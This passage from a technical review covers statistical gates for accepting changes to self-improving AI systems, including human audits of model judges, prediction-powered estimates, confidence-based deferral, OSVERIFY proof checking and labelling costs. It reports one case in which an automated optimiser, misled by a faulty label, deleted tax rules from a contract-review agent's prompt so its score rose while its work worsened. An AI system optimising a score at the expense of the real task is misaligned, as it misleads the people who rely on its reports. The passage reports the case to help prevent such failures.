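Tolerating small losses makes it easier to accept real improvements, because the gate no longer has to distinguish a small gain from no change. But the losses can add up, because each new version is compared with the latest incumbent and the baseline falls along with the system. If a gate allows each version to be one point worse than the last, twenty changes can lower the score by twenty points without a single false acceptance.

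In 2021, Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem in medical prediction software that changes after approval, where it is called bio-creep. According to Wu and colleagues, the 2021 study examined how often approval policies let through harmful changes and beneficial ones. It also found that policies with a fixed error budget gradually lose the ability to approve anything.

TRUST's guarantee does not rule out gradual decline. With ε at 10 points, four accepted updates that each lower the score by 9 points would reduce it by 36 points in total and leave the false evolution rate at zero. The theorem on TRUST's final gain accounts for this by subtracting every tolerated loss. Over 30 rounds, these losses could total almost 300 points on a 100-point scale, so the theorem alone can't rule out a collapse. No collapse occurred in the experiments, where the largest average fall in any setting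 was 0.27 points.

A developer can prevent the decline by also comparing each candidate with a fixed reference, such as the original system. If every accepted version must be within one point of that reference, the total loss is at most one point, however many changes the loop makes. Each extra test needs its own share of the error budget. A limit on severe errors works the same way if α is the same for every candidate. The error rate may rise from one version to the next, but no correctly accepted version exceeds the limit.

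## Human audits

The tests in the last two sections assume that every held-out case is already correctly labelled "error" or "no error". For many severe errors, only people can supply that label. Expert labels are expensive, so developers try to learn as much as they can from each one.

### Three uses of a human label

Human auditors can estimate the judge's error rate, decide cases that the judge defers to them, or provide labels for correcting the judge. Each use calls for different cases. Estimating the error rate requires a random sample, deferred cases are those where the judge is unsure, and the most useful cases for correcting the judge are those it gets wrong.

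Correcting a judge can mean retraining it, rewriting its prompt or adjusting its ratings afterwards. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* adjusts the ratings. It assumes that each response has an underlying human preference score, and models the judge's deviations from it as a linear function of measured features. If a judge overrated long answers, for example, the model could estimate the effect of length and subtract it. In tests with six judges on two benchmarks, the adjustment brought the ratings closer to human ones.

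A developer who wants to use the same labels to estimate a judge's error and to correct the judge must estimate first, because the judge will look more accurate than it is on labels already used to correct it.

### Why the sample must be random

Suppose a judge screens 10,000 outputs and flags 200 as severe errors. The outputs contain 300 severe errors, 150 among the flagged cases and 150 among the other 9,800. A team that audits only the 200 flagged cases, and audits all of them, finds 150 errors and learns that three-quarters of the flags are right. It would have found the same if the judge had missed 1,500 errors instead of 150, because it never checks the unflagged cases.

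The same problem affects samples built from user complaints or from cases where two judges disagree. These samples are useful for finding errors, but their error rate is a poor guide to the error rate across all outputs.

A random sample doesn't have to give every case the same chance of selection, as long as the developer knows each case's chance and weights the results accordingly. In the example, 400 audits give the most precise estimate when about 27 are of flagged cases and 373 are of unflagged ones. The flagged group is so small that a rough estimate of its error rate hardly affects the total, while a small change in the miss rate among the 9,800 unflagged cases affects it a lot.

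### The prediction-powered estimate

A developer who has 400 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts can combine them. Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a general method for this in 2023 and called it prediction-powered inference. Let s be 1 if people find a severe error in a case and 0 otherwise, and let s̃ be the judge's verdict on the same scale. With n audited cases and N unaudited ones, the estimate of the true error rate is

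$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unaudited}} \tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} (s_j - \tilde s_j)$$

The first term is the system's error rate as measured by the judge, and the second estimates how far that rate is off. The combined estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because any bias in the first term appears with the opposite sign in the second.

Suppose the judge flags 2 per cent of the 10,000 cases. In the 400 audited cases, it flags 8, while people find 12 severe errors. The correction is (12 − 8)/400, or 1 percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 3 per cent.

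The audited cases alone also give 3 per cent (12 of 400), because the judge happened to flag the same share of cases in the sample as elsewhere. If the sample had by chance contained four more genuine errors, all flagged, the audited cases alone would have given 4 per cent. The correction would still have been 1 point, so the combined estimate would have stayed at about 3 per cent.

The variance of the estimate, which Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, also use in their analysis, is

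$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s-\tilde s)}{n}$$

The second term depends on how often people and the judge disagree, which cannot be worked out from the totals of 12 and 8 alone. Suppose people confirm 6 of the 8 flags and find 6 errors that the judge missed. They then disagree with the judge 8 times, the standard error is 0.72 points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.6 to 4.4 per cent. The human labels alone would give an interval of 1.3 to 4.7 per cent. If people had confirmed all 8 flags and found only 4 missed errors, the estimate would be the same but the interval would narrow to between 2 and 4 per cent.

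A poor judge can make the interval wider than human labels alone would. To prevent this, a developer can take a weighted average of the combined estimate and the human-only one. The best weight on the combined estimate is Cov(s, s̃) / ((1 + n/N) Var(s̃)), which is about 0.71 here. The 400 audits then give the same precision as about 610 audits without a judge.

These intervals use a normal approximation, which is unreliable when disagreements are rare. If people and the judge had agreed on all 400 cases, the formula would give a margin of only 0.28 points, all of it from the first term. But a judge that misses severe errors in 0.7 per cent of all cases has about a 6 per cent chance of showing no misses in 400. An acceptance gate that needs an exact bound can use the Clopper–Pearson bound on the human labels alone. For 12 errors in 400, that bound is 4.8 per cent at a failure level of 0.05.

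### No more than twice the labels

More judge verdicts reduce only the first term of the variance. With an unlimited number of them and the best weight, the judge multiplies the effective number of human labels by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that this correlation sets the best saving that any unbiased method can achieve. Their main theorem then shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, the saving is at most a factor of two.

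The reason is easiest to see when the judge answers the same yes-or-no questions as the model and marks the model wrong whenever their answers differ. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, at least half of the answers it marks wrong are right. A mark of "wrong" is therefore weak evidence, and a few lines of algebra show that ρ² cannot exceed one half. Suppose the model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge marks all 100 wrong answers as wrong but also 100 of the right ones. Both are 90 per cent accurate, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label used with the judge is as informative as 1.8 labels without it.

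In experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chat responses, Dorner and colleagues found that model judges cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This is a problem for an improvement loop, because the judge saves fewer human labels as the system catches up with it.

The limit does not apply when judging is easier than the task. In the example of the 10,000 outputs, the judge is wrong on 2 per cent of cases while the system makes severe errors in 3 per cent, so a larger saving is possible in principle, but the actual saving is only a factor of about 1.5.

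Using the judge without human labels would be worse. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the truth on a share r of cases can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 1 − r. Two models' scores must differ by more than 2(1 − r), or 20 points at 90 per cent agreement, before the judge's ranking is guaranteed to be correct. The judge can even reverse the ranking. If several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, the best of them also correctly answers the most questions the judge gets wrong, so it disagrees with the judge most often and receives the lowest score.

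### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

A biased estimator can escape the factor-of-two limit. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose constrained maximum likelihood, which treats the judge's error rates as unknowns but restricts them to a plausible range. Let TPR be the share of severe errors that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless cases that it flags. If the true error rate is θ, the judge flags a share of all cases equal to

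$$\mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\theta$$

In the example, TPR is 6/12, FPR is 2/388 and θ is 3 per cent, which gives the observed flag rate of 2 per cent. Anyone who knew TPR and FPR exactly could work out θ from the judge's flags without any more human labels. The judge would then multiply the human labels by 1 + (N/n)ρ², which is 9.7 in the example and would keep growing with the number of verdicts.

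In practice, nobody knows these rates exactly, so Shen and colleagues estimate them from the audited cases and build a 75 per cent credible interval for each. In the example, the intervals would be about 35 to 65 per cent for TPR and 0.3 to 1.3 per cent for FPR. A program then searches for the values of θ, TPR and FPR that make all the observed labels most probable, keeping TPR and FPR within their intervals. Without the intervals, the method is as precise in large samples as prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

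The constraints can bias the estimate of θ. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case in which the developer fixes TPR and FPR at single values. If these values are wrong, collecting more data shrinks the variance of the estimate but does not remove the bias. The constrained method therefore has lower mean squared error when data are scarce, but higher error once the squared bias exceeds the reduction in variance that the constraints provide.

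When errors are rare, FPR is the critical value. By their formulas, the constrained estimate in the example has the lower expected squared error only if its bias is below about 0.63 points. It would take a mistake of almost 12 points in the fixed TPR to produce that much bias, but only 0.36 points in the fixed FPR. With four times as much data of both kinds, the tolerance would halve.

Shen and colleagues tested the version with intervals on toxic comments and on responses from Alpaca-7B, the model used in the *Safe RLHF* experiments. Its mean squared error was up to about 9 per cent lower than that of unbiased alternatives, roughly the improvement expected from 10 per cent more labels. A version that estimates separate error rates for each level of judge confidence reduced the squared error by up to about 30 per cent when there were few labels. The biases were small in these tests, but the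 theory covers fixed values, not intervals built from the same labels. The method therefore suits monitoring better than certification.

### Letting the judge pass on doubtful cases

Estimation says how often a judge is wrong overall, but not which verdicts to trust. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let the judge decide only when its confidence is high. For a comparison x of two responses, with f(x) as the judge's preference and c(x) as its confidence, they look for a threshold λ such that

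$$\Pr\big(f(x) = \text{human majority} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

with a failure level of δ. They find λ by fixed-sequence testing with Clopper–Pearson bounds, starting from the highest threshold.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence measure is poor, but the judge may then decide fewer cases. Language models greatly overstate their confidence, so Jung and colleagues prompt the judge five times, each time with example preferences from a different human annotator, and average the resulting probabilities. With GPT-4-turbo on a benchmark of chat responses, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095. Replacing the annotators' preferences with random ones still cut the gap to 0.113, so most of the gain came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating real people. The real preferences helped more on summaries.

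When a judge isn't confident enough, the method passes the comparison to a stronger model with its own confidence threshold. If no model meets its threshold, the comparison is left undecided. Jung and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random splits of a set of summaries, with 500 comparisons for calibration, a target of 90 per cent agreement and δ = 0.1.

| Method | Comparisons decided | Runs that met the target |
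|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, when it reports 90% confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set by the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Jung and colleagues' cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The methods in the last two rows decide almost the same share of cases, but without the statistical test the threshold misses the target about half the time, as in Tong, Feng and Li's simulation.

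Jung and colleagues send undecided cases to stronger models, but a developer could send them to human reviewers instead. About 4,430 of every 10,000 similar comparisons would then need human review. The guarantee weights all disagreements equally, so the 10% disagreement it permits could include every severe error.

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) object in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that the method assumes the judge's disagreement with people falls steadily as its confidence rises, which may not be true. They train a separate model to rank cases by the risk of disagreement. The objection matters more for coverage than for safety, because fixed-sequence testing is valid for any order set in advance. But if a few confident errors make a high threshold fail, the judge decides very few cases.

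### AURA

Jung and colleagues' method sets its thresholds once. In Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, the estimates of which verdicts to trust change as human labels arrive. AURA keeps, for each comparison, a probability that people would agree with the judge. It starts from a small set of human-verified comparisons and repeats four steps:

1. It trains a network to predict agreement from the difference between a reward model's internal representations of the two responses.
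2. It adjusts each prediction according to similar comparisons and to verified ones nearby.
3. It revises the uncertain cases again, raising the probability near trusted agreements and lowering it near disagreements.
4. It selects unresolved comparisons for people to check and adds their answers to the verified set.

The loop stops when the estimates and the verified set stabilise. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge under assumptions that include a shrinking budget for the third step. Their theorem does not show that the estimates are correct.

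Choosing uncertain cases directs human reviews to where they are most likely to change a verdict. But the reviewed cases are then not a random sample, so the judge's error rate on them will usually be higher than its overall rate. And if the judge is wrong on a class of cases that resemble its successes, AURA may never send one to a person. A developer with 400 reviews could guard against this by using 300 for uncertain cases and 100 for random ones. If the reviewers agreed with the judge on all 100 random cases, a disagreement rate above 3 per cent would be unlikely.

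### OSVERIFY

In some work, people must make every final decision, and the judge can only reduce the number of cases they review. A system that proposes solutions to open mathematical problems may produce hundreds of wrong proofs for each right one, and only a few specialists can tell them apart. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces OSVERIFY for this situation. It aims to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a set share of valid ones. This is a Neyman–Pearson limit on lost discoveries instead of missed dangers.

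Let v be the share of candidates that are valid, f the share of valid candidates that the verifier wrongly rejects, and h the share of invalid ones that it rejects. Experts then review a share v(1 − f) of all candidates that are valid and a share (1 − v)(1 − h) that are not. The number of reviews for each valid solution found is the total divided by the valid part:

$$1 + \frac{(1-v)(1-h)}{v\,(1-f)}$$

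If 1 per cent of candidates are valid and there is no verifier, experts review an average of 100 candidates for each valid one they find. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5 per cent of valid candidates. If it also rejects 38.4 per cent of invalid ones, experts review about 65 candidates for each valid one. If it rejects 70.4 per cent, they review about 32. Out of 10,000 candidates, they would find 95 of the 100 valid ones in either case, but the higher rejection rate would reduce the number they review from about 6,200 to 3,000.

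Those two rejection rates come from Nie and colleagues' experiments. The lower one comes from a simple method that prompts a language model 16 times to judge whether a solution is correct and rejects the solution if enough of the answers are negative. Prompting it more times hardly helps, because the extra answers only give a more precise estimate of the model's average answer.

OSVERIFY checks a solution with an error proposer and an error validator. The proposer first looks for errors in the whole solution. It then splits the text into two parts, and each part into two again, and looks for errors in each piece with the full solution as context. It is designed to miss as few errors as possible, so it also reports trivial and imaginary ones. The validator receives one proposed error at a time and judges 16 times whether it is unreal, minor or substantial enough to invalidate the solution.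 The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any proposed error receives, and OSVERIFY rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

The design rests on the idea that checking a specific claimed error is easier than finding one. In one comparison, a model distinguished substantial errors from spurious ones with an area under the curve of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but valid solutions from invalid ones with only 0.68. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the reference labels came from another language model for the individual errors and from people for the solutions.

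Nie and colleagues also trained the validator by reinforcement learning on 1,687 proposed errors. For invalid solutions, an error entered the training set only if a model with access to the correct answer judged it substantial in at least three of five votes. The table gives the share of invalid solutions rejected under a 5 per cent cap, with gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model.

| Benchmark | Valid and invalid solutions | Voting | OSVERIFY | With trained validator |
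|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 50 and 58 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 37 and 163 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35 and 59 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

At the trained validator's rate on Putnam100, the number of reviews per valid solution would fall from 32 to about 12. OSVERIFY also rejected more invalid solutions than voting when both methods had the same token budget, so extra computation does not explain its advantage.

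### Whether the cap holds on new solutions

OSVERIFY met the 5 per cent cap in these experiments, but this does not certify that it would meet the cap on new solutions. Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to report the results. On Putnam100, a 5 per cent cap allows two rejections among 50 valid solutions. Even with a threshold chosen beforehand, two rejections in 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to 12 per cent. Certifying a 5 per cent cap with a failure level of 0.05 requires at least 59 valid solutions, even if OSVERIFY accepts all of them, and none of the three benchmarks contains that many.

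A separate test used 100 other valid Putnam solutions to choose the threshold, with a failure level of 0.10. At that level, a 5 per cent cap allows at most one of the 100 to score above the threshold. OSVERIFY could then reject a solution only if all 16 votes on some proposed error were "substantial". It wrongly rejected 2 of the 50 valid test solutions and caught 45 of the 58 invalid ones. Simple voting caught none, because too many of the valid calibration solutions had received 16 negative votes.

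This guarantee holds for solutions like those used in calibration. But the valid solutions in Putnam100 are official ones, whereas language models wrote all the invalid ones, so differences in style may have helped the verifier. In real use, a model would write the valid solutions too. Nie and colleagues also kept only invalid solutions that GPT-5.5 had judged invalid and experts had then confirmed, which leaves out the most deceptive ones. Hard2Verify avoids both problems because models wrote all its solutions and experts labelled the individual steps. OSVERIFY's lead over voting is smaller on Hard2Verify.

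Nie and colleagues ran OSVERIFY with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all of them, which experts confirmed, though the main results still held after correction. OSVERIFY also passed proofs of three open conjectures, and experts then accepted those proofs. These cases show that the method can be useful in research, but they give no error rates.

### When the auditors are wrong

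All these methods treat human labels as correct. The prediction-powered estimate corrects the judge towards the auditors' labels, and its interval does not account for their mistakes. In the example with 12 severe errors in 400 cases, auditors who miss a fifth of severe errors would turn a true rate of 3.75 per cent into an estimate of 3 per cent. False alarms distort the estimate more when severe errors are rare. If auditors wrongly mark 1 per cent of harmless cases as severe errors, about 4 of the 12 are harmless.

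Small error rates also matter for the experts who use OSVERIFY. With 32 reviews per valid solution, an expert who wrongly approves 2 per cent of invalid proofs would approve about six invalid proofs for every ten valid ones. The true figure could be higher, because the invalid proofs that get past a verifier are likely to be the more convincing.

Expert labels contain such mistakes. Nie and colleagues re-examined every solution in Hard2Verify, which mathematicians with PhD-level training had labelled step by step. They found that five of the 42 solutions labelled valid were wrong, and another expert confirmed this. One cited a theorem that does not exist. Another, about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, assumed that every cut runs all the way across the large one, which can be false with only three smaller rectangles. With the original labels, a perfect verifier would have appeared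 to reject 12 per cent of valid solutions and would have failed a 5 per cent cap on such rejections.

Re-examining every label is expensive, so developers are tempted to recheck only those that the judge disputes. This favours the judge, because every correction raises its measured accuracy, while labels that share its errors go uncorrected. Having a second auditor recheck a random subset is fairer, and helps estimate how many errors both auditors missed. Suppose the first auditor finds 12 severe errors in the subset and the second, without seeing the first one's answers, finds 10, including 8 of those 12. If their misses are independent, this suggests that the second auditor detects about two-thirds of severe errors, so the true number is about 15, one more than the 14 they found between them. If both tend to miss the same subtle errors, the true number is higher.

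Two careful people may prefer different summaries without either being mistaken. Jung and colleagues deal with this by defining the right answer as the majority's, so a judge can be counted as wrong on a case that split the annotators three to two. For severe errors, a developer can instead count a case as an error if any qualified auditor objects. This rule is stricter, but it lets the most cautious auditor set the standard.

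Processing can also introduce errors into labels that people gave correctly. In Wahi's contract-review project, reviewers recorded whether each clause broke the rules, which words were at fault and why. A program that turned their feedback into reference labels looked for a particular string in the metadata. If the string was missing, the program labelled the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. For example, it labelled as compliant an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses.

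The agent under test correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then treated the correct report as an error to fix and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The agent's score rose while its work got worse. Keeping the labels out of the optimiser's reach would not have prevented this, because nobody tampered with them. Stopping the program at the missing string instead of filling in a default would have exposed the fault, and so would comparing each label with the reviewer's written reason.

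## What the constraints cost

A strict gate requires human labels and computation, causes delay, and rejects some improvements. The labels are the most visible of these burdens, but they are often not the largest. Rejected improvements are easy to overlook because they don't appear as an expense.

### Four costs

Computation can be the smallest burden when cases already have labels and a program can score them. In Wu and colleagues' image-classifier experiment, training took 4.09 hours on one graphics card, and the two confirmation tests, with 25,000 comparisons each, took 63 seconds of inference. Labelled data was scarcer, since the researchers reserved 49,968 labelled images for confirmation, almost as many as the 49,977 they used for training.

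Delaying a better version loses the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. If a service handles 1,000 requests a day and a change would prevent failures in 2 per cent of them, a month of testing allows 600 avoidable failures. If the gate rejects the change, the service continues to have 20 avoidable failures a day, or 7,300 a year, until another candidate achieves the same improvement.

In Wu and colleagues' integration experiment, a gate that refused every candidate ended about 30 points behind the gates that tested candidates. Such a gate never makes a false acceptance, so it has a perfect safety record by that measure, but the measure leaves out the severe errors that the incumbent keeps making.

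A gate that tests proposed changes can accept almost none of them. In the simulations where the largest available gain was 0.10, SGM accepted an average of 0.3 useful changes over 40 rounds and left 17.4 unaccepted. Testing each candidate at the 5 per cent level accepted 1.3. These counts overstate the loss because a later proposal can offer the same gain again.

### Cases needed to detect a gain

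Let μ be a candidate's true gain, δ_k the failure level of the test, and b the chance of missing the gain. A Hoeffding test on n paired cases accepts the candidate if its measured gain exceeds √(2 ln(1/δ_k)/n). With probability at least 1 − b, the measured gain is no more than √(2 ln(1/b)/n) below μ. The test therefore detects the gain often enough if μ exceeds the sum of these two margins, which gives

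$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\delta_k}} + \sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{b}}\right)^2$$

With δ_k = 0.05 and b = 0.2, detecting a 10-point gain takes about 1,800 cases, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 45,000. The spending rule described earlier gives the tenth test a level of 0.00045, which raises both figures by about 80 per cent.

The formula gives a sufficient number of cases for this test, but other tests need far fewer. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that each difference lies between −1 and 1, so it allows for the largest possible variance. An exact paired test counts the cases that only one version gets right, and needs a smaller sample when such cases are rare. The last two columns below assume that the versions disagree on 20 per cent of cases.

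| True gain | Hoeffding, level 0.05 | Hoeffding, tenth test | Exact paired, level 0.05 | Exact paired, tenth test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1,800 | 3,300 | 130 | 350 |
| 5 points | 7,200 | 13,100 | 510 | 1,400 |
| 2 points | 45,000 | 82,000 | 3,100 | 8,700 |

For graded scores, a developer can use an empirical Bernstein bound, which replaces the largest possible variance with the measured one. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for paired evaluations. If the variance is 0.2, its two-sided 95 per cent margin is 4.0 points with 2,000 cases, compared with 6.1 for Hoeffding's bound. With 200 cases this advantage disappears because the Bernstein bound includes an extra term that is large in small samples, and both margins are over 19 points.

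### A ceiling set by the rule

The acceptance rule can prevent further improvement even with more data. Cai and colleagues study agents that rewrite their own harness (the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model). Let J be the current agent's average reward, between 0 and 1, and Z its failure rate.

Their Two-Gate rule sets two requirements. The candidate must gain enough on tasks that the current agent fails. On tasks that the agent already handles, the expected reward may change by at most d per task on average, and gains on some tasks do not cancel losses on others. To be safe, the rule treats the whole permitted change as a loss. The gain on failed tasks must therefore exceed (1 − Z)d plus an allowance for measurement error. That gain can't be larger than 1 − J, the distance to a perfect score, so the rule can accept a candidate only if

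$$J < 1 - (1-Z)\,d - \varepsilon$$

where ε is the measurement error on tasks already handled and on the failure rate.

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and d is 0.05. Even with perfect measurement, the rule accepts nothing once the agent succeeds on 95.2 per cent of tasks. If ε is 0.03, that threshold falls to 92.4 per cent.

A second rule, Measured-margin, deducts the losses it measures for each candidate, plus an error allowance. Suppose an agent succeeds on 97 per cent of tasks, and a candidate fixes a third of the failures, a gain of 1 point, and breaks nothing. Two-Gate would require a gain of at least 4.85 points, more than the 3 available. Measured-margin deducts no loss and can certify the gain if the total error allowance is below 1 point. With the same data and matching limits, Measured-margin accepts every candidate that Two-Gate accepts.

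Measured-margin still needs more evidence as the agent improves, because the available gain shrinks. For one family of examples, Cai and colleagues show that it is enough for the numbers of failed tasks, reference records and runs per task each to grow roughly as 1/(1 − J)². Halving the distance to a perfect score then quadruples each number and multiplies the total runs by about 16. They also prove that, in the worst case, the expected number of candidate runs for any valid procedure with a fixed failure rate must grow at least as fast as 1/(1 − J). The constant in this bound is too small for the bound to be useful in setting a budget. With Z at 0.2 and J at 0.99, it requires only two runs.

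Their trial on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming tasks, suggests that a validation gate can reject many outputs that meet the target. Three methods of generating changes produced 288 outputs, and only two passed validation on 48 tasks. On separate audit tasks, between 26 and 39 per cent of each method's outputs met the target by point estimate, though the intervals for these shares were as wide as 13 to 65 per cent. The target also allowed an average change of 0.50 per task, up or down, on tasks already handled, so meeting it does not prove an overall improvement.

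The evidence for one refused candidate is firmer. In fresh runs on the audit tasks, its overall gain was at least 5.6 points, with 95 per cent confidence. Validation had estimated its gain on failed tasks at 14.6 points, but it was refused because the lower bound of that estimate was 3.8 and the rule required 5.

### Spending judge calls

A prompted judge may give the same response different scores on different calls, so developers often call it several times and average the results. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, ask how to divide B calls among K responses so that the largest error in any average score is small. If the variance σ_i² of each response's scores is known, their ROBIN algorithm gives the next call to the response with the largest σ_i²/n_i, where n_i is the number of calls it has already had. Each response ends up with calls in proportion to its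 variance, and with probability at least 1 − δ the largest error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{B}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}}$$

(The theorem as printed omits the factor of 2 that its proof produces.) Equal allocation replaces the sum of the variances in the bound with K times the largest variance. If a tenth of the responses have a variance of 1 and the rest 0.1, equal allocation needs about five times as many calls to reach the same bound.

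The variances are unknown in practice, so the practical version, ROBIN-HOOD, first calls the judge equally often on every response, then allocates the remaining calls using a cautious estimate of each variance. Saha and colleagues tested it on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a data set with human ratings, by drawing from 30 stored ratings per response. With GPT-4.1 nano rating helpfulness, the largest error after 50,000 calls was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for equal allocation, which still had an error of 0.29 after 100,000 calls.

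ROBIN-HOOD is reported to roughly halve the number of calls needed. Across two judges and four qualities, 50,000 calls allocated adaptively did at least as well as 100,000 allocated equally in four of the eight combinations and somewhat worse in the other four. The first phase used 20,164 calls, and choosing its length poorly removed nearly all of the advantage at 50,000 calls. The method's theorem would require about 385 calls per response in that phase, which adds up to far more than the whole budget, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

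An acceptance gate usually needs an average over cases, which changes how judge calls should be allocated. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) explains that repeated calls reduce only the judge's random variation, while new cases also reduce the variation between cases. In a test on MMLU questions without a judge, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that making every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of adding questions first.

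Adding judges can stabilise a ranking of systems more than adding test items. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a third judge improved stability more than doubling the number of items did. *CyclicJudge* (2026) assigns judges in rotation, so that differences in their leniency cancel out without extra calls. Neither rotation nor repeated calls can remove a bias that all the judges share.

### A budget for ten rounds

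Suppose a team spends ten rounds improving the prompt of a judge that blocks attacks, and tests one candidate per round. A candidate must miss at most a share α of attacks and let through more harmless inputs than the incumbent. For each requirement, the team allows a failure level of 0.05 over the run, split equally across the ten rounds, so each test has a level of 0.005. The team labels fresh cases every round. It uses the zero-failure test for attacks and, for harmless inputs, an exact paired test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain it seeks.

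Every price and quantity in this list is assumed:

- A human label costs $5 and a judge call $0.01, which are the illustrative prices in Saha and colleagues' introduction. A label takes three minutes.
- Each round's search uses 10,000 judge calls, and people audit 100 random verdicts per round at the same price as labels.
- Four of the ten candidates are real improvements. Each misses 0.1 per cent of attacks and brings exactly the gain sought. The other six bring no improvement.
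- The candidate and the incumbent disagree on 20 per cent of harmless inputs.

| Limit α | Gain sought | Certification labels | Labelling and audit hours | Judge calls | Real improvements refused, of 4 | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 points | 3,400 | 220 | 106,000 | 1.1 | $23,000 |
| 1% | 10 points | 7,700 | 430 | 110,000 | 2.1 | $45,000 |
| 0.5% | 10 points | 13,000 | 700 | 115,000 | 2.9 | $71,000 |
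| 1% | 5 points | 14,800 | 790 | 124,000 | 2.1 | $80,000 |
| 1% | 2 points | 64,300 | 3,300 | 223,000 | 2.1 | $329,000 |

Human work makes up at least 95 per cent of every bill. If two reviewers each label for 20 hours a week, the labelling in the second row takes 11 weeks and that in the last row takes more than a year and a half. The table's figures apply only if the team has a supply of attacks. If attacks made up 1 per cent of traffic and the team had to find them by random sampling, it would have to sample about 52,800 requests for each round at the 1 per cent limit.

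A stricter limit requires more labels and rejects more good candidates, because each additional attack is another chance for a candidate to miss one. At a limit of 0.1 per cent, the bill would be about $283,000. A candidate that misses 0.1 per cent of attacks would then pass the attack test only about once in 200 attempts, so the team would pay for ten rounds and almost certainly not accept any candidate.

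If the service receives 1,000 harmless requests a day and each wrongly blocked request costs $1, refusing a 10-point improvement costs $100 a day. Assuming that gains add up, the refused improvements in the second row cost more than the entire bill after about seven months, or after three weeks with ten times the traffic.

The small gains accepted in the last row, however, save about $38 a day and would take 24 years to repay the bill. A team with that little traffic should not try to certify 2-point gains. The smaller test designed for 10-point gains would not help, because a 2-point gain would pass its quality check only 2 or 3 per cent of the time.

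### Lowering the bill

Buying more labels can lower the total cost. In the second row, the zero-failure test uses 528 attacks and passes a good candidate 59 per cent of the time. A test that permits one miss uses 740 attacks and passes a good candidate 83 per cent of the time. Over ten rounds, the extra labels cost $10,600 and save about three-quarters of an improvement, which is worth $28,000 a year under the same assumptions.

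The table already includes the saving from paired tests. If the harmless pass rate rises from 60 to 70 per cent, testing the two versions on separate cases would take about 1,050 labels per round, compared with 240 for paired tests. Pairing requires running the incumbent again, which takes little compute here. It saves no labels on the attack test, which compares the new version with a fixed limit, α, rather than with the incumbent.

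Early stopping, as in PACE, saves the most labels when a candidate is clearly better. It saves labels only if people label cases while the test runs, since labels bought in advance are already paid for. It also makes small gains somewhat harder to detect. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, the best possible test at a level of 0.05 would have detected a gain of 0.10 73 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for their betting test. ZayxShawn advises against PACE when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a useless change.

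Screening drops weak candidates before they reach the held-out data. In the worked example, a screen on 200 labelled training cases would pass nearly every candidate with a 10-point gain and fewer than half of the useless ones. This would save about three tests, or 2,300 labels. The saving would be smaller if candidates had adapted to the training cases. A very small screen does more harm than good. Wu and colleagues' screen of four observations passed only 39 per cent of candidates with a gain of 0.10, and by the same calculation it would pass 31 per cent of those with no effect.

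Running fewer tests saves the most labels. If the team combined its changes in pairs and ran five tests, each could have a level of 0.01, and the certification labels in the second row would fall from 7,700 to about 3,300. But the team would wait longer for each gain, and a harmful change could be accepted along with a good one or cause both to be rejected. Generating more candidates increases the number of labels needed. Cai and colleagues point out that a larger pool is more likely to contain a good candidate, but with a fixed evaluation budget each candidate gets fewer cases and a stricter test, so the chance of accepting an improvement can fall.

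## When a certificate no longer applies

A certificate limits a system's error rate only under four premises:

1. Future cases resemble the held-out cases.
2. Each case gets one try.
3. The system in use is the one the developer tested.
4. The error that the test counted is the error that matters.

Held-out data cannot show whether these premises will still be true after deployment. Each premise has failed in experiments, and each failure has a partial remedy.

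### When the cases change

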